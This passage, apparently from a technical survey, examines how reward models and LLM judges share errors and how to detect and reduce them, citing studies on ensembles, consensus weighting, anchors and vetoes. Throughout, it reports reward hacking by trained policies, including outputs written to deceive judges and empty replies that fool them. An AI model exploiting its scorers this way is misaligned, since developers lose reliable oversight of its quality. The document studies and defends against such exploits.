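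|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 1.66 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 3.31 | 2.32 |
| Mean of five scorers | 1.90 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 2.89 | 2.66 |

When one scorer chooses the output, the new score is about a point lower than the winning score because it no longer includes the choosing scorer's own error, but it is still 0.66 too high. When five scorers choose, the new score nearly matches the winning score. The output is better, but it also contains slightly more shared error, because averaging reduces the individual errors that the search could otherwise exploit. A close match between the two scores therefore shows only that little of the scorers' individual error remains.

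### An evaluator that had not seen the preference data

Eisenstein and colleagues suspected this problem, so they graded their policies with two evaluators. One was the larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, and the other was Google's language model PaLM 2, which had not seen those comparisons. They prompted PaLM 2 to pick the better of two outputs, sampled eight verdicts with the outputs in each order, and took the majority. Because this was expensive, they did it only for policies trained with the largest reward models.

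The two evaluators, a larger reward model and PaLM 2, broadly agreed about best-of-n sampling but not about reinforcement learning. The larger reward model's scores for the Reddit summaries were still rising at the weakest KL penalty, while win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as policies moved further from their starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward used in training can overestimate a policy.

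Nobody rated these outputs by hand, so PaLM 2's ratings could be the wrong ones. But the researchers counted exploits in similar policies, such as summaries twice the usual length, which make it more likely that the larger reward model scored these outputs too high.

Training scorers on separate preference data may not be enough to prevent shared errors either. In a 2022 experiment discussed by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in two and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gap may understate the reward hacking, because the reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data.

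A new scorer reveals part of the problem. During reinforcement learning on the Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Developers still rely on agreement between scorers as a check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) regrades a policy's answers with two judges from different model families and argues that the policy could not have raised these scores by replaying its training signal. This holds for errors peculiar to the training judge, but the policy could still have raised the scores by exploiting errors that all three judges share.

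The study also treats the two judges' disagreement on about 12% of items as a sign that they score independently, but the disagreement rate depends on accuracy too. The earlier pair of judges, each right 90% of the time with errors correlated at 0.3, disagree on 12.6% of items. Two judges with independent errors disagree about as often if each is right 94% of the time.

### How often exploits carry over

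Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for poor outputs that leading reward models overrate. They attacked one model from Skywork and two from Nvidia's Nemotron series, and each had a different weakness. Attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks did not transfer between the Nemotron models. This is good evidence that reward models have many errors of their own, which a panel could catch.

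The search by Bukharin and colleagues is weaker evidence that shared errors are rare, because it looked for outputs on which two reward models disagreed, and an error that both models share does not cause disagreement. They acknowledge that the search may miss outputs that all the reward models overrate.

Optimising against a whole panel has the opposite effect. In the table above, shared error makes up 40% of the winner's total error when one scorer picks the winner and 77% when five do. The exploits it finds should therefore transfer to other scorers more often. Zhou's experiment fits this prediction, as training a policy against three judges also led a fourth to accept far more wrong answers.

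More recent measurements of transfer mostly concern LLM judges. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) reports one weakness shared by the tested judges, many specific to one judge, and transfer that was stronger in one direction than the other. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges from several developers wrongly accepted the same content-free replies.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked transfer during training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy answered medical and science questions, and a single judge rewarded it for each rubric criterion an answer met. At regular checkpoints, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

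| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel avoided many of the weaker judge's errors, so the check worked here. The problem also appeared on an external medical benchmark, where the policy trained with the weaker judge lost a quarter of its earlier gain by the end of training. The weaker training judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. The panel may make some of these mistakes too, which Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out.

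The same three panel judges also reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they had the rubric. With it, they preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

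About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalised mistakes or padding. Because they all apply the same incomplete rubric, judges from three companies can agree that a policy has improved. The judges could also be wrong when they don't use the rubric, but the trained policy's answers did contain more incorrect claims.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports the clearest case of an exploit that passed a check with a new judge. The large judge gpt-oss-120b detected the failures described earlier, which came from small judges that gave a score without reasoning first. Other small judges in the study had learned to imitate the large judge's written reasoning, and policies trained against them also scored highly with the large judge. When the researchers read the outputs of these policies, they found text designed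 to deceive judges instead of real answers.

One of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also scored 89.6% on creative writing in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. That put it slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Policies based on two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

Agreement between judges on ordinary outputs did not predict which exploits would carry over from one judge to another. The table shows how closely three small judges agreed with the large one (100 is perfect agreement).

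| Small judge | Agreement with the large judge | Did the policy also fool the large judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, imitates the large judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 4B, learned to reason without imitation | 85.1 | No |
| 14B, gives a score without reasoning | 87.8 | No |

The exploits that carried over to the checking judge had worked on a judge that learned its reasoning from the checking judge. This resembles the preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured, in which a judge favours models trained on its own answers. A developer choosing a new judge for a check therefore needs to know how it was trained as well as who made it.

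### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

Developers also use agreement to decide which scorers to trust. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that agreement within a panel is often treated as reliability, on the assumption that averaging cancels each judge's bias. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how far that trust is justified when the judges differ in design.

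One study compared three LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five judged the same items from seven public benchmarks with human ratings. Because LLM judges reason before they answer and decision models do not, one might expect the two types to make different mistakes.

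For the seven datasets with graded ratings, the next table shows how closely Jev and the three LLM judges agree with each other and with the human labels, and how closely each human rater agrees with the other raters. The measure is a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large differences more heavily than small ones.

| Rated material | Judges with each other | Judges with labels | Raters with each other |
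|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in chats with a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with each other more than with people on every dataset, and still did when the Decider replaced Jev. This alone does not prove that they share errors, because noise in human labels can produce the same pattern. Suppose judges with no shared error correlate with quality at 0.8, and the labels correlate with it at 0.6 because each comes from only a few people. Two judges then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but with the labels at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. On four of the six datasets with several raters,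 the judges matched the labels better than the raters matched each other, so noise probably explains part of the gap.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) recommends making this comparison before interpreting consensus. Its judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a product on different users. These results are a better standard than a few raters' opinions, although a test with a close result is noisy too. Sixteen votes from one model with one prompt were equivalent to only about 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

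Rao and Callison-Burch found stronger evidence of shared error in the decision models' most confident mistakes. They took the 12 wrong answers in each dataset about which Jev was most confident, 84 in all, and checked whether the LLM judges gave the same wrong answers. They compared this with how often each judge gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. This baseline accounts for a general tendency to rate too low, which would by itself make judges agree on many wrong answers.

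The LLM judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's confident errors (50.3% expected) and 86.5% of the Decider's (47.9% expected). More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's. Among all of Jev's errors, the judges most often repeated those where Jev was most confident. Confidence and agreement can therefore mislead a developer about the same outputs.

Some of these may not be real errors. On the datasets with several raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes. The raters followed each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges saw criteria rewritten by the researchers. If the raters used conventions missing from the rewritten criteria, every judge would miss them in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch consider this plausible but did not test it. Whatever the cause, no jury of judges was reliably better than its most accurate member.

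### Choosing, filtering and weighting by consensus

As the earlier three-scorer example showed, keeping the scorers that agree most can discard the best one. Weighting scorers by agreement can similarly give the best one the least weight. Suppose four of five scorers share a preference for long answers and the fifth does not. Quality and the length preference each have variance 1 and are unrelated, and each scorer's own error has variance 0.5. Any two of the four then correlate at 0.80, but each correlates with the fifth at only 0.52. The fifth agrees least with the others, yet its correlation with quality is 0.82, compared with 0.63 for each of the other four.

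| How the developer combines the scorers | Weight on the fifth | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the scorer that agrees least | 0% | 0.69 |
| Weight by the strongest shared variation | 12% | 0.73 |
| Equal weights | 20% | 0.76 |
| Keep only the fifth | 100% | 0.82 |
| Best weights, if quality is known | 69% | 0.86 |

The second row uses the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most variation in the scores. Both methods based on agreement do worse than a plain average because they give less weight to the only scorer without the error. The last two rows do better, but a developer cannot find them without an anchor.

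Rao and Callison-Burch's essay data may contain a real example. The Decider matched the human rating exactly on 47.1% of items, compared with 29.8% for the Google judge and 13–15% for Jev and the other two. But the judges agreed less on average when the group included the Decider (0.34) than when it included Jev instead (0.38), so a developer choosing between the two by consensus would have kept Jev. Nobody has explained the Decider's advantage, and the exact figures depend on how the researchers rounded the labels, nearly half of which fell midway between two ratings.

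Filtering training data by consensus can do harm even if it removes every wrong label. It can also fail to remove any of them. Suppose four of five scorers always pick the longer of two answers because of the length preference, while the fifth always picks the better one. The better answer is the longer one in 60% of comparisons. If the developer keeps comparisons on which at least four scorers agree, every comparison remains, and 40% have the wrong label.

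If the developer requires all five scorers to agree, the only comparisons left are those in which the better answer is longer. Every remaining label is right, but the longer answer always wins. A reward model cannot learn from these comparisons that length and quality differ, because the filter removed every example in which they conflict.

When judges differ mainly in how noisy they are, weighting by agreement can help. *AGORA* (2026) learns weights from the judges' scores alone. On 100 random groups of judges from three benchmarks, its combined scores correlated better with human ratings than those of standard methods did. But any bias that all the judges share remains in the combined scores, and the paper recommends against using the method to replace human evaluation when the stakes are high.

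Dawid–Skene, an older method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, had mixed results in Kohli's nine-judge test. It was right on 70.7% of items in the main test, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another task it was slightly better than the majority vote, at 89.5% compared with 88.7%.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates quality from hidden confounding factors. By default, it takes quality to be the factor that causes the strongest shared variation between judges. The method reduced error by up to 26.8% in tests on 12 public datasets, so this assumption can work well. The assumption fails if a common bias causes more of the shared variation than quality does.

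Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest either using a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor that influences all the judges most evenly. In the five-scorer example, the second method would pick quality, because the fifth scorer has no length preference. If all five had that preference, quality and length would influence them equally, and the method could not be used to tell the two apart. This is an example of Afrin and Shihab's result that scores alone cannot separate quality from an error that every scorer shares.

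### When agreement is good evidence

The value of agreement depends on how often the scorers would also agree on a bad output. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an accepted answer is right = prior odds × P(all accept | right) / P(all accept | wrong).

Agreement among judges is strong evidence that an answer is right only when they rarely agree to accept wrong answers. In Zhou's maths experiment, about 20% of the policy's answers were right. Before training, three judges unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers. Even if they accepted every right answer, a unanimously accepted answer had at most a 36% chance of being right. After training, they accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average, and the chance fell to at most 28%.

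Scorers are less likely to share an error when they have fewer causes of error in common. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had four models from different developers solve each problem without seeing one another's work or the candidate answers, so a persuasive wrong solution could not influence them. Wrong answers to a maths problem also tend to differ. If all four models fail, and each independently has a 50% chance of giving the most common wrong answer, all four give it only one time in 16. Judges that only accept or reject answers do not have this advantage.

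The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Liu also used their consensus to choose among 12 answers from one model. On 30 AIME problems, the consensus picked a right answer 56.7% of the time, which was every time the 12 included one. A majority vote among the 12 answers was right 36.7% of the time. On the science questions, the advantage was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

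Liu's test also involved very little optimisation, since the 12 answers came from a fixed model that had never trained against the panel. Agreement means less after a long search for high scores, even if the people running it did not intend to fool anyone. In safety testing, for example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that an attack with a higher measured success rate may simply be better at exploiting the judge.

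A developer can only learn how often scorers agree on bad outputs by testing the scorers on similar outputs of known quality. This check matters most when verdicts look unanimous because, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) observes, measures based on disagreement have trouble finding errors that most judges share. The outputs used in the check also have to come from the same stage of optimisation as the outputs being scored. In the reasoning study, the small judges matched the large judge well on ordinary outputs but then rewarded text designed to deceive both.

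Scorers with good average results can also fail together on one category of answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, LLM judges agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Agreement between two judges was informative, since the annotators disagreed 8.4 times as often on answers that divided the judges as on answers where the judges agreed. Yet the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Individual judges rejected about 5% of the answers that people had labelled simply correct, but 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one.

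## Telling shared error from quality, and reducing it

The riddle judges' shared errors were detectable only because people had labelled the same answers. Scores alone cannot distinguish shared error from quality, so a developer needs evidence from outside the panel. Human labels, exact checkers, counterfactual pairs and logical contradictions can all provide such evidence, but each reveals only some errors.

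### Human labels on optimised outputs

The most direct way to tell shared error from quality is to have people rate the optimised policy's outputs. Labels on ordinary outputs are not enough, because optimising for high scores favours outputs that the scorers overrate. With 400 comparisons between the trained policy and its starting point, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 5 percentage points. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid crowd workers a dollar per judgement. At that price, 400 comparisons cost $400 with one judgement each and $1,200 with three.

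A sample of this size can show a general decline but may miss a narrow one. Only 17 of the 750 training questions in Yue and Vance's experiment asked for the capital of a former state, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two of them. They recommend counting refusals separately for each kind of question, which works if the developer has picked the right kinds.

Human labels also contain noise. Three crowd workers labelled each of 200 answers from the same study and agreed only moderately (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the items they settled, their combined verdicts still matched those of a strong LLM that had seen the reference answers 93% of the time. Combining votes cancels much of the noise but keeps any preference that most raters share. If people rank attractive faces too high, an image scorer with the same bias will look accurate when judged against their labels.

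### Exact checkers

For maths, code and short factual questions, a program can compare an answer with a key or run tests on it. Each check takes very little compute, and a persuasive style does not affect the result. But a program cannot check most open-ended writing, and a correct final answer can still come from wrong reasoning.

Checkers also make mistakes. On NQ-open, a set of real search questions, Yue and Vance's answer key looked for exact matches with short reference answers. It rejected 37–39% of the answers that a closer check counted as right, compared with 4–13% on two other datasets. Llama students trained with this key said "I don't know" to 70% of new questions and ended up slightly worse than before training. Four of six Qwen students refused every question. If a developer measured a panel of judges against such a key, all the judges that correctly accepted answers the key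 rejected would seem to share an error.

A checker also needs outputs of varying quality. Afrin and Shihab tried to use programming tests as an anchor, but the small language model they tested solved none of the problems. Because every program failed, the tests could not show which scorer chose better.

### Counterfactual pairs

If two outputs differ in only one feature, the difference between a scorer's two scores is the sum of that feature's effects on quality, on the shared error and on the scorer's own error. Averaging over many pairs and scorers reduces the effect of the scorers' own errors. Human comparisons of the same pairs estimate the effect on quality, and subtracting that estimate leaves the feature's effect on the shared error. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method to find that reward models favoured length and jargon more than people did.

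Rewriting the outputs takes little effort, because a language model can do it, but the human comparisons are still necessary. Without them, a developer cannot tell whether a preference for lists is an error or a taste readers share. The rewrites may also change more than the intended feature. The main limitation is that the method tests only features someone has thought of, and few developers would have thought to write pairs testing whether judges distrust the capitals of former states.

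### Why one stronger judge is a weak anchor

Developers without human labels or an exact checker often measure error against a stronger reward model or judge. Suppose its score is q + n, where n is its own noise. The measured error of scorer j is then

(q + c + u_j) − (q + n) = c + u_j − n.

Noise in the anchor affects every scorer's measured error equally, so it looks like shared error. If five scorers have errors with variance 1 and correlation 0.4, and the anchor's noise has variance 0.5, the measured errors have variance 1.5 and covariance 0.9, so their correlation appears to be 0.6. The panel then seems to be worth 1.5 independent votes instead of 1.9. The noise doesn't change how much the scorers disagree with each other, so their disagreement can't reveal the problem.

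A stronger judge can also hide shared error. If it has the same flaw as the panel, its score is q + c + n, so c cancels and the measured error is only u_j − n. In the same example, the measured correlation would be 0.45. That is close to the true 0.40, but all of it would come from the judge's noise, so a plausible figure from a single judge does not show that the measurement worked.

### Correcting the noise with two anchors

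Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two anchors, with scores q + n₁ and q + n₂. Let e be the error of the panel's mean score. The developer measures it against each anchor separately, which gives e − n₁ and e − n₂, and then calculates the covariance of the two results:

cov(e − n₁, e − n₂) = var e − cov(e, n₁) − cov(e, n₂) + cov(n₁, n₂).

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's error, the last three terms are zero and only var e remains. Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation of four scorers, where the true variance of the mean error was 0.625.

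| Variance of each anchor's noise | Estimate with one anchor | Estimate with two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The correction fails if the anchors share an error. If both had the panel's shared error c, the estimate in this simulation would drop to 0.125 and the panel would look far better than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a judge from outside the panel. But if a checker measures the target perfectly, a second anchor is unnecessary, so the correction matters most for open-ended outputs, where independent anchors are hardest to find.

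Suitable anchors are hard to find among real models. Afrin and Shihab tested two reward models from outside the panel as possible anchors, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. On school maths problems, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42. They ranked a correct answer first on 73% and 66% of the problems that had one, not far above the panel's 62%. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21. Two anchors that measure the same quality with independent noise should be positively correlated, so these two probably did not meet that assumption. The correction has worked only in simulation so far.

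### Contradictions that prove a shared error

A developer can find some errors without labels, because a model that accepts two incompatible claims must be wrong about at least one of them. Gorbett and colleagues extend this idea to two models. They use pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The share of pairs where this happens is called the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

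In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, and the contradiction proves that they share an error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones. Counting contradictions therefore gives a lower bound of 6% on the shared error rate, which is actually 10%.

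Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method using only verdicts can raise this floor. If the other claim in a pair were the true one, the same verdicts would be a shared error instead of agreement on the truth. Afrin and Shihab's proof about scores uses the same kind of argument.

The floor detected 71–98% of the false agreement between models' yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this false agreement came from models that answered yes too readily. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds, the floor detected 30–78%. For probes fitted to both claims of each pair, it detected 5–77%. Training a scorer to be consistent can lower the floor towards zero without removing the errors it shares with other scorers.

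This limits the method for reward models in particular. A reward model's scores imply the same preference whichever answer comes first, so the floor is always zero. An LLM judge can pick the first answer in both orders, so that its preference reverses when the answers are swapped. If two judges do this on the same pair, and one answer is better, they share an error when the worse answer comes first.

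The check takes little compute, but someone has to construct the pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, two models can accept them without error, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Ranking the claims that both models accept

The floor counts some shared errors but misses the consistent ones. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' internal activations to rank the claims that both probes accepted. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random shared error above a random correct agreement, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

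On new claims from its training dataset, the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.82. Of the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious, 31–48% were shared errors, compared with 5–18% of claims chosen at random. On datasets outside its training data, the AUROC fell to about 0.65. For some pairs of models it was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to rank shared errors as less suspicious than other claims.

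The detector does not seem to find anything specific to shared errors. It did as well with one model's activations as with both models', and simple probes trained only to separate true claims from false ones reached 0.90. Judging the claims more accurately is therefore more useful than modeling how two models fail together.

Another method ranks claims by the confidence of the less certain probe. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and it reached 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. It is a reasonable way to choose claims for review, but it puts the most confident shared errors last. Such errors can be common. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's most confident mistakes.

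### Outputs unlike the familiar ones

When reward models all extrapolate wrongly in the same direction, disagreement between them cannot reveal the error, but distance from familiar outputs might. InfoRM, the reward model Miao, Ding and colleagues built in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), makes this distance easier to measure. It compresses each response into a set of numbers, z, and predicts the preference from z alone. Training favours information that predicts human preferences and penalises anything else z retains about the response.

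The researchers calculated the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for outputs of the starting policy. They then measured how far a new output lies from the usual ones with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

The distance D gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary outputs vary little. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, D was much larger for outputs that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking than for the policy's other outputs. Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of D from the reward during training. They also track the share of outputs that are further away than 99% of ordinary ones should be, and a developer can use a rise in this share to decide when to stop training.

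One comparison used two copies of Llama 2 7B, one trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty and the other trained on the mean score of an ensemble. On prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy in 51% of cases and the ensemble's policy in 14%, with ties in the rest. But GPT-4 also identified the hacked outputs, by looking for common patterns, so an exploit that fooled both InfoRM and GPT-4 would have passed as a normal response.

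*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty in best-of-n sampling. A small network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed network on typical responses, and a large prediction error suggests that a response is unfamiliar. The method requires only prompts, which are much cheaper than labelled comparisons.

Distance measures how unusual an output is, not whether it is wrong, so a distance penalty may hold back real improvements and can miss an exploit that looks ordinary, such as the reply "I don't know". *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a case in which policies with more conservative preference training produced responses closer to a reward model's training data, yet the uncertainty of the reward-model ensemble rose.

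Developers can also ask a language model to look for reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets to test how well models do this. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 on its main set of open-ended tasks, but the four best were less accurate on records of multi-step tool use. Extra training helped on average, but the gains did not carry over between types of task. Such a detector is also a learned scorer, so it may miss the same exploits as the judges it checks.

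### Changing the scorers or their training data

An ensemble of models from different pretraining runs can reduce errors that nobody has identified. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64 test, this cut losses by about a third. Such an ensemble still has errors that come from the preference data its members share, and pretraining several models is expensive. Replacing a member with a much less accurate one can also make the ensemble worse.

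Bharadwaj and colleagues instead targeted particular errors by retraining reward models on counterfactual pairs. They searched the Skywork comparisons for pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then added the feature to the rejected answer, and they trained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer to the altered one.

Retraining reduced the average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement dropped by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

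The method predictably causes these increases because the feature always appears in the worse answer of a new pair, so the reward model learns to score it lower. That helps when a model overrates the feature, but the original models chose lists about as often as people did and agreeable answers slightly less often. Adding the feature to some of the better answers might prevent the overcorrection.

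The method can reduce an error in every reward model trained on the new pairs, but only if the developer already knows about the error. It could also introduce a new shared error, because GPT-4o edited every altered answer and the altered answer was always the rejected one. Several reward models could therefore learn to penalise the same traces of GPT-4o's style. The researchers tested which answers the reward models preferred but did not use the models to train a policy, so it is unclear how well the correction would hold under optimisation.

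### Rewarding what the other scorers ignore

Adding more scorers does not help if they all fail to measure the same aspect of quality, as most of the image scorers did with broken structure. Hong and colleagues therefore added a scorer, ArtifactReward, that measures only that aspect.

The method needed only about 200 images with and without artefacts, because it used them to improve a prompt rather than to train a network. The prompt asked a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure examined the model's mistakes, generated new wordings and kept those that best separated flawed images from clean ones. One resulting prompt mentions irregular lighting and blending errors and contains an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no".

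ArtifactReward reached 80% accuracy on the 202 test pairs, while the best existing scorer reached 68%. Hong and colleagues then added it to the rewards they had used to train Janus-Pro. GPT-4o graded the images from the smaller version of Janus-Pro on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Original reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetics without ArtifactReward | Aesthetics with it |
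|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Realism improved in every case. For the larger version of Janus-Pro, training with HPSv2 alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. Aesthetics fell whenever HPSv2 was part of the reward, although this may partly reflect less saturated colours.

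ArtifactReward only partly corrects one known gap. It still scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so longer training could favour the artefacts it misses. The grades also come from GPT-4o rather than people.

### Combining preferences, checklists and vetoes

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, from October 2026, combines several corrections. In its main experiments, the generator FLUX.2-dev was trained on rewards from a preference model and two checklists of yes-or-no questions. One checklist tests whether the image contains what the prompt requested. The other tests for unwanted additions and counts only when the prompt calls for a literal result.

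The second checklist was necessary because the first introduced a new exploit. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A policy trained without the second checklist also put a solid toy horse on the table, which made the requested toys easier to recognise. But applying the second checklist to every prompt overcorrected, reducing one background to plain white.

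The researchers then examined 205 failures of the resulting policy and found two recurring exploits. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made images look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each and used it as a veto. If z is an image's preference reward relative to the average, a detected exploit changes it to

min(z, 0).

An image with the exploit loses any advantage it gained from the preference model, but an image without it gets no extra reward. This worked much better than rewarding images for passing the detectors, with a win rate against the untrained generator of 63.5% rather than 52.6%.

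The next table shows such win rates with each of two preference models, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints, which hides some of the damage from longer training.

| Reward | New preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| With a checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| With both checklists | 64.2% | 58.1% |
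| With both checklists and the veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two policies' weights | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The checklists account for most of the gain. The veto did not improve the overall result, but it changed where the policy failed. With the new preference model, the policy in the third row clearly lost on 204 of the 1,000 test prompts and the policy in the fourth row on 234, but they both lost on only 92. This helps explain why averaging their weights worked.

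Blind human votes on the Arena leaderboard confirmed the improvement. The final policy's Elo rating was 69 points above the original generator's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The policy with both checklists but no veto was 57 points above the original, and the 12-point difference between the two policies is within the margin of error.

These votes are better evidence than another judge's verdicts, but they are not fully independent of the training. The new preference model had learned from votes on the same leaderboard, so a bias shared by the leaderboard's voters could raise both the reward and the rating. A single vision-language model answers all the questions in the checklists and detectors, so any mistake it tends to make can affect several parts of the reward at once. The detectors also cover only the exploits that the researchers found by looking at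 failures.

### Rewarding a model for its own majority answer

Yue and Vance tried removing the judge. Before training, the student answers each training question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the key for that question. If fewer agree, only "I don't know" earns a reward. The method needs 24,000 short answers for 750 questions, whereas a judge has to grade up to 30,720 answers in each training run.

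Across six combinations of student and dataset, students trained with this reward scored an average of 0.2 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those trained with the true answer key (95% interval: 1.1 points lower to 0.7 higher). They also kept most of the former capitals that students trained with the judges had given up.

The method works here because the students mainly learn when to answer. Even training with the true answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions. A student's consistency is often a good guide to whether it is right, and it does not depend on how a judge treats former states.

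In experiments by Rentschler and Roberts and by Zhou, other models that judged themselves ended up hacking their own reward. The policy could learn to write wrong answers that its judge would accept. Yue and Vance's students have an answer key fixed before training, and making a wrong answer more persuasive does not make it match the key any better.

The student's repeated answers can also be used to check a judge before training. Yue and Vance suggest having the judge grade the answers that the student gives consistently, and counting its rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, training will probably make the student stop giving them.

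This reward removes the errors that judges share, including unknown ones, but replaces them with the student's own confident mistakes. Qwen was overconfident on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, where 29 of its 32 answers had to agree before they were right half the time. With the threshold at 20, it learned to answer almost everything and finished 3.4 points below the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled answers to find the right setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was still a better grader, by 2.0 points on average. The method also requires answers short enough to match exactly, so it does not extend directly to essays or images.
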